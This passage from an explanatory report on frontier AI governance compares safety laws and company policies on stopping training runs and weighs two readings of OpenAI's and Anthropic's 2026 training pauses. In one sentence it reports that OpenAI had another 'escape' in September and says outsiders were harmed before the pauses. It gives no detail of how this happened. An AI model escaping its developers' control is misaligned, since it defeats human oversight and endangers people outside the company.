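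Finally, letting a company relax its rules when a rival is less careful can make those rules ineffective, because the company can nearly always find such a rival. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its old pledge to pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

| Instrument | Stated consequence | Who can stop a run | Outside reader | Penalty | Exception for competition |
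|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable; unclear for the start of a run | The company | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Narrow, for exceptional cases |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the company's framework promises | The company | The public and a state office | Up to $1 million per violation | Depends on the framework |
| Seoul commitments | No development if risks stay above the thresholds | The company | None required for assessments | None | None stated |
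| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Delay for highly capable models in two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Readers of its risk reports; some outside reviews | None in the policy | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework and training guidelines | Safeguards at Critical; a safety case for reinforcement learning | Senior managers, with vetoes under the guidelines | Assessors, by agreement | None in either document | Yes, in the framework |
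| SB 1047 as introduced (never law) | No training if the risk is unreasonable | The developer; a court if harm is imminent | A state office | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Officials may block training if safeguards don't match capability | Public authorities | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not specified; liability for negligence remains | None described |

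Of the instruments in force, the EU's has the strongest combination of an outside reader and a penalty, but it is weakest at the start of training. Amodei's proposal would fill that gap with a risk assessment when a company starts to train a new frontier model, and another when it starts to use one internally. This goes well beyond Anthropic's draft bill, which would give officials almost no power before training. Amodei's proposal is still an outline, and Congress hasn't adopted it.

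### Two readings of the pauses

The favourable reading is that the companies stopped when they should have. OpenAI and Anthropic halted expensive work without waiting for a court or regulator, and found real faults during the pauses. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means that laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's November decision strengthens this reading considerably, because the company acted before the training run began and no incident had prompted it.

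The less favourable reading is that the summer's pauses came after outsiders had already been harmed, and that each company decided for itself when to restart. OpenAI restarted its large run in August, had another escape in September and resumed on 1 October. Axios also noted that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and that neither company was guaranteed to take enough time in future. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, and calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

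Both readings fit the events. The pauses are good evidence that companies can stop frontier training without ruining themselves, which weakens the claim that any delay is commercially impossible. But they are poor evidence that companies will stop when a forecast is the only warning. Amodei himself wrote that the only way to ensure widespread compliance was to put the rules into law.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic would delay pre-training until at least January. Its next decision will be a harder test than its last because, if the safeguards still fall short, the company will have to give up more of its lead, this time as a listed company whose competitors have had six more weeks to train.
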